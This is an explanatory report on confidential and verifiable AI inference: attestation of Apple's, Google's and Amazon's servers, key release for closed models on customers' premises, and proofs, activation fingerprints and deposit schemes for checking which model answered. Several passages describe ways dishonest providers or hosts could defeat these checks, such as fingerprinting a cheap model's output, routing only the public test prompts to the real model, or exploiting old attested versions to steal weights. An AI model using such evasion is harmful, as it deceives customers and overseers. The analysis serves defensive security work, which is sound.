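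Meta's Private Processing serves WhatsApp. Meta writes the software but relies on AMD for CPUs and Nvidia for GPUs, whereas Google designs its own AI chips. Meta's *Private Processing technical whitepaper* (2025), last revised in October 2026, covers how the company releases, validates and withdraws each piece of software, and how a phone checks a server against trusted values built into the app. Meta also controls the app that performs the check. Of the three companies, Apple has gone furthest in dividing control of the hardware, and it gives outsiders the most to test, at least for the version on its own chips.

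Apple's own ranking makes sense as a sequence, but it deserves more caution because its top level closely matches what Apple had just built when it presented the ranking. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, presented the four levels at the June conference, as Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports. Level 0 relies on company policy. Level 1 adds sealed, auditable servers, and Level 2 adds public transparency and anonymous users. Level 3 requires defences against advanced side channels and supply-chain tampering. Krstić argued that most systems in use reach Level 1 at best.

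### One company on every side

Apple says that even Apple cannot see the data PCC processes. But Apple makes the phone, writes both the server software and the code that checks it, and alone decides which releases the phone accepts. The hardware can show that a server runs an approved program, but a program Apple approved could still keep users' data.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small demonstration of this based on Apple Reference Image, a feature that sends a raw photograph to PCC, which checks that it came from a real iPhone sensor and produces a certified picture. They wrote two servers that process photographs and put both on a simulated transparency log. The first server only processed the photographs. The second also ran one step of AI training on a 64 × 64 pixel copy of each photograph and saved part of the gradient, the adjustments that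 the training step would make to the network.

That small file was enough to recover the picture. For a single image, the adjustment to each weight in a neuron equals the adjustment to the neuron's bias (a constant that the neuron adds) multiplied by the brightness of one pixel. If the bias adjustment is 0.5 and three pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the saved weight adjustments are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. Dividing each by 0.5 recovers the brightness of each pixel.

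Both servers passed every check on all 27 photographs and returned identical files. The second server took at most about 2 milliseconds longer in a typical run and saved about 48 kilobytes per picture. When the researchers removed its measurement from the log, the client rejected that server.

The experiment did not involve Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple trains on users' photographs. The result was also nearly guaranteed, since they wrote and approved both programs. But it does show that approving and logging a program does not guarantee that it keeps nothing. Somebody still has to read the program, and Apple makes that harder by publishing compiled code with the helpful labels removed. The researchers recommend cutting the photograph software off from permanent storage and outgoing connections unless it needs them, and having independent reviewers check those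 permissions. That would be easier than searching a large program for a hidden training step.

Apple can answer that cheating would be risky, because the company would have to log the bad release where researchers could later examine it, and could not aim the release at one person without breaking its own design. A user who distrusts Apple this much also has a more basic problem, because the phone's operating system has access to every message before PCC does. I find the first point stronger, since a phone holds one person's data and the servers handle everyone's.

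 The log also does little during the delay of up to 90 days before some programs appear.

Apple requires evidence from two independent vendors before it trusts a sensitive component in Google's data centres, but a release of the PCC server software needs only Apple's signature. Apple could apply a similar rule to its software by requiring a second organisation to examine and sign each release. Apple could then no longer approve, on its own, a program that kept users' data. Lit Protocol already requires several signers to approve a change to its application on Phala.

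## Running closed models on a customer's own machines

Apple's devices withhold users' data from Google's servers until those servers show which software they run. When a customer wants to run a closed model on its own premises, the developer can withhold the unpublished weights until the customer's servers do the same. Most such customers have strict rules about where their data may go. Turkish banks, for example, must keep their systems and data inside the country, an Akbank executive explains in Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). In April 2025, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its latest models for on-premises use, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*.

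A contract alone would not protect the weights, because they are ordinary files that a customer could copy and go on using without paying.

### Three parties with different secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties in confidential inference. The model's owner wants to hide the weights from the other two, and the data's owner wants to hide the prompts and answers. The host wants to assure both owners that it can't read the weights, prompts or answers.

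When a closed model runs on a customer's own machine, the customer both owns the data and hosts the model. The model's owner therefore has to protect the weights from a party that controls the building, the power and the network, and that would save money by copying them. The customer can protect its data more easily than in a cloud, because it can cut the machine's outside connections if it suspects the model's software of leaking documents.

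Both sides depend on the loading program, which decrypts the weights and reads the prompts. If the model's owner builds this program alone, the customer cannot rule out a hidden function that copies its data, and if the host builds it alone, the owner cannot rule out one that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the source code and check it against a reproducible build. Publishing the code poses little risk to the owner, because the program should contain no secrets. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the full software behind Model Vault for a related reason, though its aim is to protect customers from Cohere itself.

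### How the key reaches the machine

Key servers handle short keys rather than huge files, so the owner encrypts the model in two layers. In a toy version, the model has a single weight, 412, and encrypting a number means adding a key to it. The owner picks a data key, 57, and stores the weight as 469. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, 300, to get 357. The second key never leaves the owner's key server.

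1. The owner sends the customer 469 and 357, which the customer can store anywhere.
2. The customer starts the loading program in a TEE, and the program creates a one-time key pair.
3. The program sends the key server 357, the one-time public key and an attestation report that covers that key.
4. The key server checks the report and compares its measurements with the owner's policy.
5. If they match, the server computes 357 − 300 = 57, encrypts the 57 with the one-time public key and returns it.
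6. The program decrypts the 57 inside protected memory, computes 469 − 57 = 412 and passes the weight to the GPU over an encrypted link.

The host sees 469, 357 and a reply it cannot decrypt. The key server never handles the weights.

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, automates these steps for Kubernetes. It puts each pod, a group of containers that run together, in its own small virtual machine. In the design Nvidia describes, a key broker forwards the virtual machine's evidence to a separate attestation service. This service compares the evidence with reference values and can pass parts of it to Nvidia or Intel to check. If the evidence passes, the broker issues a token, which the virtual machine exchanges for the key.

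Attestation also has to identify the program requesting the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system that attests a whole server, so two pods on the same server produce the same report. A malicious pod could have obtained another pod's key, so the company had to give each workload its own provable identity. Its policy releases the key only to one exact program with specified start-up options, because the same program started with different options might expose the weights.

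### What a policy can refuse

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a hospital until 30 June and approves version 5 of the loading program.

| The hospital's machine requests the key | Does the server send it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, running version 5 | Yes | Everything matches |
| 4 March, running a version 5 altered to save the weights to disk | No | The measurement differs |
| 5 March, running version 5 with debugging on | No | A debugger could read the weights |
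| 6 March, running version 4, which has a known flaw | Only if version 4 is still on the approved list | The evidence is genuine |
| 2 July, running version 5 | No | The licence has ended |

The risk from old software versions is easy to overlook. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can start an old, flawed program, pass attestation legitimately, and then use the flaw to steal the model's weights. A customer can keep every version it has ever received, so the model's owner has to remove each flawed version from the attestation policy promptly.

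OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published an open standard for such policies in September 2026. Its Weight Custody Manifest lets a model's owner sign the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights, and withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. But the public test suite uses made-up evidence and skips the GPU's cryptographic checks, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). Passing all 91 tests therefore shows that the program follows the rules, but is little evidence about any particular machine.

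### Ending a licence on a running machine

The refusal on 2 July has no effect if the hospital's machine already has the key. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up. If the hospital started its machine on 20 June and never restarts it, the weights stay in protected memory and the model keeps running after the licence ends. The owner cannot recall the key, and the hospital can block any shutdown command because it controls the network.

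The owner can prevent this by making permission expire. The loading program would request new permission at intervals and erase the weights if none arrived. The hospital could not remove this rule without changing the program's measurement, and the key server would then refuse the altered program.

With hourly approval, the hospital could use the model for at most an hour after a cancellation, but a longer internet outage would stop its service. Monthly approval would keep the service running through nearly any outage, but the hospital could use the model for up to a month after a cancellation. To enforce the interval, the program needs a clock that the hospital cannot slow down or reset.

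An owner could use the same method to force a security update by approving only the newest version. A regulator could use it too if a law made the owner's approval depend on public rules.

### Protecting the key server

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key server.

- **The host's cloud.** This is the most convenient choice, since some clouds can already check attestation before releasing a key. But a thief who took over the owner's cloud account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights.
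- **The owner's own machine.** This keeps the policy away from the host, but the owner has to build a secure key server, protect its connection and check attestation correctly.
- **Inside the TEE with the model.** The key never leaves protected memory, but some TEEs cannot store it reliably, so the machine might have to stay on permanently.

When a model is licensed to a customer, keeping the key server on the model owner's machine seems the best choice, despite the work involved. If the key server ran inside the customer's trusted execution environment (TEE), the owner could not remotely refuse a key without adding a separate approval check.

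The paper also suggests keeping the key server offline except when a machine has to load the weights. This works well for a model that loads a few times a year. Frequent licence checks need a server that is always online, but a separate server without access to the keys could handle them.

Even if the key server works perfectly, the customer still has the encrypted weights, possibly for years after its licence ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list "harvest now, decrypt later" as a risk, in which a thief stores encrypted weights until someone leaks the key or breaks the encryption. A customer running the model on its own premises could do the same without stealing anything.

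For models with dangerous capabilities, the paper relies on RAND's recommendations for resisting theft by states. These require a TEE with protection against physical attacks, a key generated and kept inside it, and audited code. Today's server TEEs mainly defend against software attacks, so a server in a customer's building would not meet that standard, no matter how good its key policy was.

### What companies offer as of December 2026

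| Product | Who supplies the machine | Who runs the software | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, air-gapped (no outside connection) | Google or another seller | Google supplies it | Generally available since 2025 |
| Gemini, connected | Customer | Google | Preview in 2025, now with full documentation |
| Gemini through Cirrascale | Cirrascale or customer | Cirrascale, with Google's model | Preview in April 2026 |
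| Claude through AWS AI Factories | Amazon | Amazon | Announced in December 2026 |
| OpenAI models through AWS AI Factories | Amazon | Amazon | Announced, with availability depending on location |
| SpaceXAI models on Dell servers | Dell | Not specified | Announced in May 2026 |

### Gemini on customers' servers

In April 2025, Google announced that it would bring Gemini to customers' premises (Shirodkar, 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*). The service uses Google Distributed Cloud, Google's product line for running its cloud software outside its own data centers. When Google released the air-gapped version later that year, it cited encouraging early feedback from five customers, including Singapore's GovTech agency and the Japanese telecom KDDI. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* calls them early adopters, but neither account describes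 what they run or how much they use the service.

The connected version has the clearest public account of how the protection works. According to Google Cloud, the customer buys a particular Dell server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and gives Google the server's identifying numbers. A Google technician then visits to install the software. Gemini runs in confidential virtual machines that regularly exchange attestation messages with Google over the internet. If the exchange stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes.

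This is the expiring permission described above, used in a real product. Google presents it as a security measure, but it should also let Google stop the model by refusing to continue the exchange. The drawback is that a 31-minute internet failure can shut down a model running in the customer's own building.

Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says that all customer data stays within the customer's local network. The customer cannot easily confirm what the heartbeat contains, but it can measure the traffic, and a large outflow of data would be hard to hide.

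The choice of GPU matters more on a customer's own machine than in a cloud, because the customer could have the machine for years, while an intruder in a guarded data centre would have little time to exploit a weakness. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which encrypts neither the links between GPUs nor the memory on the chip's package. Blackwell encrypts the links, and in April 2026 Google offered a preview of Gemini on Blackwell GPUs, according to Buck's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*.

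Google's documentation for the connected version lists one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the company's smaller and cheaper line. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* advertised the newer Gemini 3 Flash in May 2026. Google may have chosen these models partly because offering them risks less than offering its largest ones.

Cirrascale, a US cloud company, sells Gemini on one eight-GPU server, in its own data centres or the customer's. Cirrascale (2026) announced the service as "now available", but VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) described it as a preview, with general release expected in June or July. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the model exists only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the server, it shuts down and records a marker, and the customer has to send it back.

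An air-gapped server cannot send Google a heartbeat, so Google cannot cancel it remotely. To get a new version of Gemini, the customer either connects briefly over a private line or receives a replacement server. A customer who refused both might keep the old version running, and Driggers did not mention an expiry date. He also did not explain how an air-gapped server gets its model back after a power cut. These details are a seller's account of its own product. VentureBeat concluded that even physical possession of the server gives no access to the weights, which is a stronger claim than the record of physical attacks on TEEs supports.

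### Claude and OpenAI's models on Amazon's machines

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced in early December that customers could run Claude in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. The customer provides space and electricity, and Amazon installs and operates the machines, which use Nvidia's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. As with the connected version of Gemini, the customer has the hardware in its building but does not manage the software.

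Amazon bases the protection on Nitro v7, the latest version of the hardware that isolates its cloud machines, and says this version gives operators no access to the AI chips. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. According to Enter.co's *Claude en centros de datos*, Amazon also says that AI Factories meet Anthropic's security requirements. Pattern Labs and Anthropic noted in 2025 that outsiders find such restrictions difficult to verify, and they relied on a 2023 review of Nitro by the security firm NCC Group, which predates v7. Neither Infobae nor Enter.co describes how the machines obtain the key to Claude's weights or whether they need regular approval.

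Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes one possible design, in which a small trusted loader runs in its own virtual machine, decrypts the data and passes it to the AI chips. The loader accepts only signed programs that several engineers have reviewed, so Anthropic can change the rest of its software often without putting the weights at risk.

The company said this work was at an early stage. It also relied on its cloud suppliers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, because not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing. That reliance would suit machines that Amazon operates better than a server run entirely by the customer.

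Anthropic also suggested that the loader could limit how fast data leaves the machine. At one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days. Another idea was to require a safety classifier's signature before the model answers, which could keep customers from removing the developer's safeguards.

Reports conflict on whether customers already use Claude on their own premises. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that Akbank already uses it for customer support and risk management. Infobae lists Akbank and the Brazilian legal technology company Forlex among organisations that want to use it, and says the oil company Petrobras is exploring the idea. Infobae's version seems more likely so soon after the launch. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026) found no stated price or date for general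 availability.

Amazon is also bringing OpenAI's models to AI Factories, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced an earlier partnership in May, under which Codex, its coding agent, would connect to company data stored on Dell systems. The announcement does not mention moving OpenAI's weights to customers' machines.

### Fortanix's tools for other model owners

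A developer without its own cloud partner can buy the key-release system. In October 2026, Fortanix (2026) announced that its Confidential AI platform supports Confidential Containers. One Fortanix product checks the CPU and GPU together, and another stores the keys in a tamper-resistant hardware module and releases them after the check passes. Spectro Cloud says its product keeps the GPU servers in the state that attestation requires.

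Fortanix says this support is available now, but that it is still developing the open-source plugins that connect its products to Confidential Containers. It says the system lets companies run frontier developers' closed models on their own premises or without an outside connection. The announcement lists more than 20 supporters, including Nvidia, Dell and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, but does not name a customer running a closed frontier model this way.

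Fortanix's air-gapped option makes it harder for the model's owner to keep control. A disconnected machine cannot contact a key server elsewhere, so the hardware module that holds the keys has to be on the customer's side of the gap. The module can protect the keys from theft, but somebody still has to administer the policy for releasing them. If that person works for the customer, the customer can approve its own requests. The owner would need to control the policy itself, for instance by having the module accept only policies that the owner has signed.

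## Checking which model answered without trusted hardware

Every service described so far depends on a chipmaker's keys and on whoever has custody of the machines. Some firms instead sell evidence about the computation itself, mainly to detect the secret substitution of a cheaper model. The NEAR AI client that received a different company's model detected this only because it compared names, and Tinfoil's measured weights rule out such a swap only while the TEE is secure.

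A provider can publish a mathematical proof of its answer, share a fingerprint of the model's internal values, or place a deposit that it loses if a rerun gives a different result. Makers of open-weight models also test the companies that host their models.

### Turning a model into equations

A provider that offers zero-knowledge proofs first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. According to Allen and colleagues, the provider then usually runs the model on a prompt, publishes the answer, and attaches a proof that the answer follows from the committed weights. Checking the proof typically takes far less work than running the model.

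To build the proof, software translates the model into constraints, equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation is right. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the software rounds the weights and intermediate values to a fixed scale. Consider one artificial neuron, which multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products, and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. With weights 3 and −2 and inputs 4 and 5, the constraints and their solutions are:

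- a = 3 × 4, so a is 12.
- b = −2 × 5, so b is −10.
- s = a + b, so s is 2.
- y × (y − s) = 0, with y no smaller than 0 or s, so the output y is 2.

A language model produces billions of such equations, but the checker can test them together by combining their errors using a random number, r, which it draws only after the provider has committed to all its values. Suppose a dishonest provider claims that a is 8 and b is −8. The first equation is off by −4, the second by 2, and the third still holds. The checker multiplies the second error by r and the third by r², which gives a total of −4 + 2r. That equals 0 only if r is 2. If the checker picks r from 101 possible numbers, the false claim passes one time in 101, and real systems pick from a range so large that a false claim has almost no chance of passing. The checker in this example sees all the numbers, whereas real systems use further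 cryptography to run a similar test on hidden ones.

The fourth constraint takes more computation to prove. Proof systems keep only remainders after division by a large prime, so their numbers aren't inherently positive or negative. Proving that one is at least 0 therefore takes an extra step, such as looking it up in a table of permitted values. Allen and colleagues identify these non-linear steps and the conversion to whole numbers as recurring sources of overhead.

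The rounding also changes the model slightly, so a valid proof from DeepProve or EZKL, two of the available tools, can cover an answer that the full-precision model would not give. The customer also has to confirm that the commitment matches the advertised weights. Many systems reveal the model's architecture even when they hide its weights.

### What a proof costs

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a research system built for language models, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking answers despite variation between GPUs, reports that a general-purpose compiler needed about 2,646 seconds per token for the same model.

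*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM also needs 23.1 gigabytes of extra GPU memory for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and takes 986 seconds to make the commitment. It lists a further 803 seconds as the time to check the proof, but *DiFR* lists this as the time to create the proof, which is more plausible given how quickly the smaller model's proof was checked.

Both papers multiply these times by 2,000 tokens and estimate weeks of computing for one long answer. This is probably too pessimistic, because a provider can reuse a commitment to fixed weights and could in principle prove one pass over the finished text instead of a separate run for each token.

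Newer tools are much faster on small models. In tests by the developers of DeepProve, a tool from Lagrange, which has its own cryptocurrency, it proved about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a 2019 model, and 86 for Gemma 3, from Google's family of smaller open models. Checking took 1 to 3.7 seconds. At 86 tokens a minute, proving a 2,000-token answer takes 23 minutes, though spreading the work over many machines raised the top rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. Lagrange advertises verification in under half a second, which may be true for small networks but was not for these language models.

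DeepProve is still available and is now open source. Lagrange's *DeepProve* lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as working models. nikkolasg (2026) writes in *DeepProve is open source* that anyone can run the benchmarks, but that the Llama 2 version is not optimised. The proof covers every layer up to the choice of the highest-scoring next token. It does not cover random selection among the most likely tokens, which many chat services use.

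Lagrange said in 2025 that it had more than forty partner organisations and that the Turing Roulette experiment had produced millions of verifiable model runs. But Allen and colleagues call DeepProve early-stage infrastructure that cannot simply replace ordinary high-volume serving.

EZKL is used where the model is simpler and the stakes justify the expense. Qiro, a lending platform, runs credit-risk models over borrowers' data and publishes EZKL proofs, so investors can verify, without seeing the data, that the stated model produced the scores and approvals. Allen and colleagues consider proofs most compelling in cases like this, where valuable assets move based on the model's answer and rerunning the model on a blockchain would be too expensive.

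Attestable, a newer service, claims to work at a much larger scale. Its case study runs Gemma 4 31B with at most 16,000 tokens of context, a sixteenth of the model's normal limit. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the launch post omits the proving time, the memory required and the name of the proof system. Outsiders therefore cannot assess the cost or the claimed level of security.

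Proving only part of a run takes less computation than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the provider commit to every internal value of a run, then reveal only the values and weights along a sampled path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds, but the proof grew to about 3.4 megabytes. Because the checker sees only a sample, it is more likely to miss a small change to the model than a full substitution.

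### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

TOPLOC is a method that a provider can add to its serving software. The provider sends a small fingerprint with each answer, and a checker with the same model weights recomputes the fingerprint. Prime Intellect, an AI start-up, developed TOPLOC with a researcher from Together AI and published the code.

1. The provider runs the model normally. At every 32nd token, its software looks at the output of the model's last hidden layer, a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and picks the 128 largest.
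2. The software packs the positions and values of those 128 numbers into a polynomial and sends its coefficients.
3. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass and picks its own 128 largest numbers at the same points.
4. The checker compares its values with the ones the polynomial gives for those positions, and accepts the answer if the differences are small enough.

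The method uses the largest numbers because rounding errors affect them least. Small values can cancel to exactly zero on one GPU and not on another.

The polynomial saves space because the provider no longer has to send the positions. In a simplified example, suppose the two largest values are 9 at position 2 and 15 at position 5. The line 5 + 2x passes through both points, so the provider sends only 5 and 2. If the provider used the claimed model, the checker finds its largest values at positions 2 and 5, and they match the 9 and 15 that the line gives there. If the provider used another model, the checker might find 12 at position 1 and 8 at position 6, where the line gives 7 and 17. The real method does this arithmetic with remainders and needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the full lists would take.

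Checking is fast because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together. A model writing an answer produces one token at a time and spends much of that time moving data in and out of memory. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Ong and colleagues report that a check takes 81 milliseconds and that the provider does 0.26 milliseconds of extra work per token.

### How well fingerprints catch a swap

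Computers store each of these numbers as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 numbers have the wrong power of two, or if the fractions differ too much on average. Ong and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters, with 400 prompts and 512 new tokens for each, on different GPUs and versions of the serving code. They also compared these models with a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

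| What the provider did | Numbers with the wrong power of two, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on different hardware or software | At most 28 |
| Added a hidden instruction to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

In the tests, the threshold of 38 mismatches separated every honest run from every dishonest one. Even a short hidden instruction to always praise tacos produced 67 mismatches.

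Quantization, the change a provider is most likely to make, is harder to detect. Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 produced similar fingerprints, and the researchers expect to tell the two apart reliably only when the provider and checker use the same hardware and software. They also expect small changes to the weights or the prompt to be much harder to detect.

A dishonest provider can get around the test more directly by having a small, cheap model write the answer, then running the advertised model over it once to produce the fingerprint. The fingerprint is genuine, but the provider has avoided the slow work of generating the answer with the advertised model. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this, because detection would require checking how the provider chose each token. *DiFR* treats such tests of the sampling step as a separate family of methods.

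A customer could also search for prompts that make rounding errors unusually large, then falsely accuse an honest provider of cheating.

### Why two GPU runs can differ

A simpler check is to run the same prompt again and compare the answers, but on GPUs even a second run of the same model may not match. GPUs round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, so adding 4 four times still gives 1,000. If it adds the four 4s first, it gets 16, and 1,000 + 16 rounds to 1,020.

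Suppose this total is the model's score for the word "yes", and the score for "no" is 1,010. The first order of addition makes the model answer "no" and the second makes it answer "yes". Every later word depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer changes too.

A GPU splits each sum among thousands of threads, which may finish in a different order each time, so the result can vary. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) trace further variation to the GPU model, the Nvidia library versions, and the number of requests processed together.

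EigenAI, the service the paper describes, removes this variation by holding constant everything that affects the arithmetic. Each request specifies the packaged program, the GPU type, the driver version and the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. Custom code gives each thread the same share of the work every time and adds the partial results in a fixed order, instead of using the common shortcut of letting threads add to a shared total whenever they finish. Faulty memory caused further mismatches during testing, so the company now requires error-correcting memory.

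In all 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, the hashes of the prompt, internal scores and answer matched. No hashes matched between an H100 and an A100, an older Nvidia chip.

Alves and colleagues, who work for the company behind EigenAI, measured only a 1.8% slowdown, but they tested with a batch of eight. According to EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview*, the service handles each request separately, whereas commercial services usually batch requests from many customers to use a GPU fully. The 1.8% figure may therefore understate the performance loss, because it does not include the effect of giving up batching.

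### A deposit that a cheat can lose

Once honest runs match exactly, a mismatch is evidence of a fault or fraud. EigenAI attaches a penalty to it.

1. The operator puts down a deposit, runs the model, and signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the answer.
2. It encrypts both and publishes them with the receipt in a shared data store.
3. For a fixed period, anyone may challenge the result. If nobody does, the answer stands.
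4. After a challenge, a committee reruns the request, and each member votes on whether the bytes match.
5. If fewer than two-thirds of the votes support the operator's answer, the operator loses its deposit. Part of it goes to the challenger and the committee.

A single honest checker can detect a false answer, but imposing the penalty depends on the committee. The design assumes that members holding at least two-thirds of the money pledged to the system are honest.

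### When cheating does not pay

Let p be the probability that somebody checks a dishonest answer and the penalty follows, S the deposit, and g the gain from cheating. A cheat gains g with probability 1 − p and loses S with probability p, so the average payoff is (1 − p)g − pS. Cheating loses money on average when p exceeds g/(g + S).

With a deposit of $10,000 and a 1% chance of a check, the expected penalty pS is $100. If the operator would gain $50 by cheating, the expected gain (1 − p)g is $49.50, so cheating loses money on average. If the operator would gain $200, the expected gain is $198, so cheating is profitable on average.

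| Gain from one false answer | Deposit | Checking probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01, by using a cheaper model | $10,000 | About 1 in a million |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | 33% |
| $2 million, by rigging a large bet | $10,000 | 99.5% |

Deposits are therefore well suited to deterring a provider that quietly cheats to save money, because it would have to cheat on many answers and each one raises its chance of being caught. If somebody checks one answer in 10,000, the provider gives about 10,000 answers on average before its first check. At one cent each, it has gained $100 by then, and it loses $10,000 when caught.

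Rigged decisions are much harder to deter, yet EigenCloud, the company's platform, promotes the service for decisions that people may want to rig. EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* gives the example of a betting market with more than $200 million in trades that depended on whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. To deter a bribed operator from falsifying one ruling of that size, the service would need a deposit in the millions from the operator or a near-certain check of the ruling.

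The condition also assumes that an operator caught cheating loses the gain. If a false ruling has already triggered a payout, the operator may keep the money and lose only the deposit, so p must exceed g/S. Alves and colleagues use this stricter threshold in one of their diagrams, although their formula gives the looser one. The stricter threshold raises the required probability from 33% to 50% for the $5,000 gain in the table. For the $2 million gain, no amount of checking would be enough.

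The scheme also needs challengers to keep checking, but they earn a share of the deposit only when they find fraud. If the penalties deter all fraud, challengers earn nothing and have little reason to continue. The paper suggests using usage fees to pay small bounties for random audits, which carry no penalty themselves but can lead to a formal challenge.

### What EigenAI and Gensyn now offer

When EigenCloud launched EigenAI as an alpha release in September 2025, it set aside tens of millions of its own tokens but did not expose them to penalties. This made S zero, so the deterrence condition could not be met unless every answer was certain to be checked. The company advised against using the service for important work and kept customers' requests to use in debugging. Customers could rerun an answer on their own H100, and EigenCloud aimed to add checks by independent operators in the general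 release.

A later EigenCloud post describes the penalties as part of how the service works. But a mid-2026 profile by Sacra, an investment-research firm, describes the platform as still in alpha, with two open-weight models. A customer should confirm that a deposit is at risk before relying on the penalties.

Gensyn uses a similar idea to settle bets. An AI model decides the outcomes on its Delphi market, which opened in April 2026, according to Gensyn (2026). The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports that the model's weights are fixed in advance and that anyone can rerun its reasoning.

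Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a system in which several untrusted providers do the same task. If their results differ, a referee finds the operation where they diverged without repeating the whole run. Allen and colleagues describe the general technique. Each provider records a commitment to the state of its memory after every step, and the referee asks for the state at the midpoint. If the providers agree there, they diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The referee then halves that part in the same way. For a run of 1,024 steps, ten comparisons isolate one step, and the referee repeats only that step. In Gensyn's system one step may be a large matrix multiplication, so the referee needs a capable computer.

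Gensyn claims identical results across GPUs and CPUs, while EigenCloud calls the mismatch between chip types "physics" and says it cannot engineer around it. Gensyn's position looks sounder in principle, since Allen and colleagues report that its software reproduces results on different hardware by controlling the order of operations, and EigenAI's paper lists the problem as future work. It remains unclear how much that control slows computation.

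Another design, TAO, accepts small differences instead. It sets an allowed error for each operation, based on measurements across many machines, and flags results outside that range as suspect. Providers can keep their normal fast software, but a dishonest provider can make changes that stay within the range without being detected.

### Tests that model makers run on other hosts

Anyone may host an open-weight model, and bad hosting damages the reputation of the model's maker. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, therefore tests other companies' versions. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains that the company does this because customers choose hosts by speed and price and may overlook differences in accuracy.

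The test focuses on tool calls, the structured instructions a model uses to operate other programs. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which documents an adapted version, the software sends a fixed set of prompts to the host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. One score measures how closely the prompts on which the host's model calls a tool match those on which Moonshot's does. It is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two counts. If Moonshot's service calls a tool on 2,000 prompts, the host does so on 1,800, and both do so on 1,520, the score is 3,040/3,800, or 80%. A separate score measures how many of the calls follow the required format.

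Moonshot's results for 15 November 2025 show why its check needs to measure both the number of tool calls and their format. Moonshot's own service made 1,958 tool calls, and the host Fireworks made 1,703, about 13% fewer. Every call from both was correctly formatted, so the format score alone would have shown no difference.

Moonshot set a lenient passing similarity of 73% because the models' outputs vary randomly, and even two honest hosts will disagree on some prompts. A host running a slightly degraded model could pass. The prompts are also public, so a dishonest host could recognise them and send only those requests to the full model. Fingerprinting every answer would make this evasion harder.

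A low score can come from faulty software rather than cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the test on vLLM and traced poor results to faults in how the software handled Kimi K2's tool calls. According to Clauday's *Moonshot ships KVV*, Moonshot later found similar faults behind strange benchmark results for K2 Thinking. Moonshot responded with a broader suite, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, released alongside its K2.6 model. The suite's six checks also cover start-up settings, reading text in images, long mathematical answers and programming tasks. This is probably the most useful check available to an honest host, because it tests whether the model works properly and not only whether the weights are right.

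### Compared with protected hardware

| Method | Who can read the prompt | Added cost | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Nobody outside it, if the hardware and code are sound | A few percent when well tuned | The chipmaker, the machine's custody and the measured code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider | 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model with zkLLM | The cryptography and the link from the commitment to the advertised model |
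| Activation fingerprint | The provider and the checker | Under a millisecond per token, plus one pass for each check | The checker, and the provider's way of choosing tokens |
| Repeated run with a deposit | The provider, and the checkers unless they use TEEs | About 2% or more per answer, plus a full run for each check | An honest majority of checkers and a large enough deposit |
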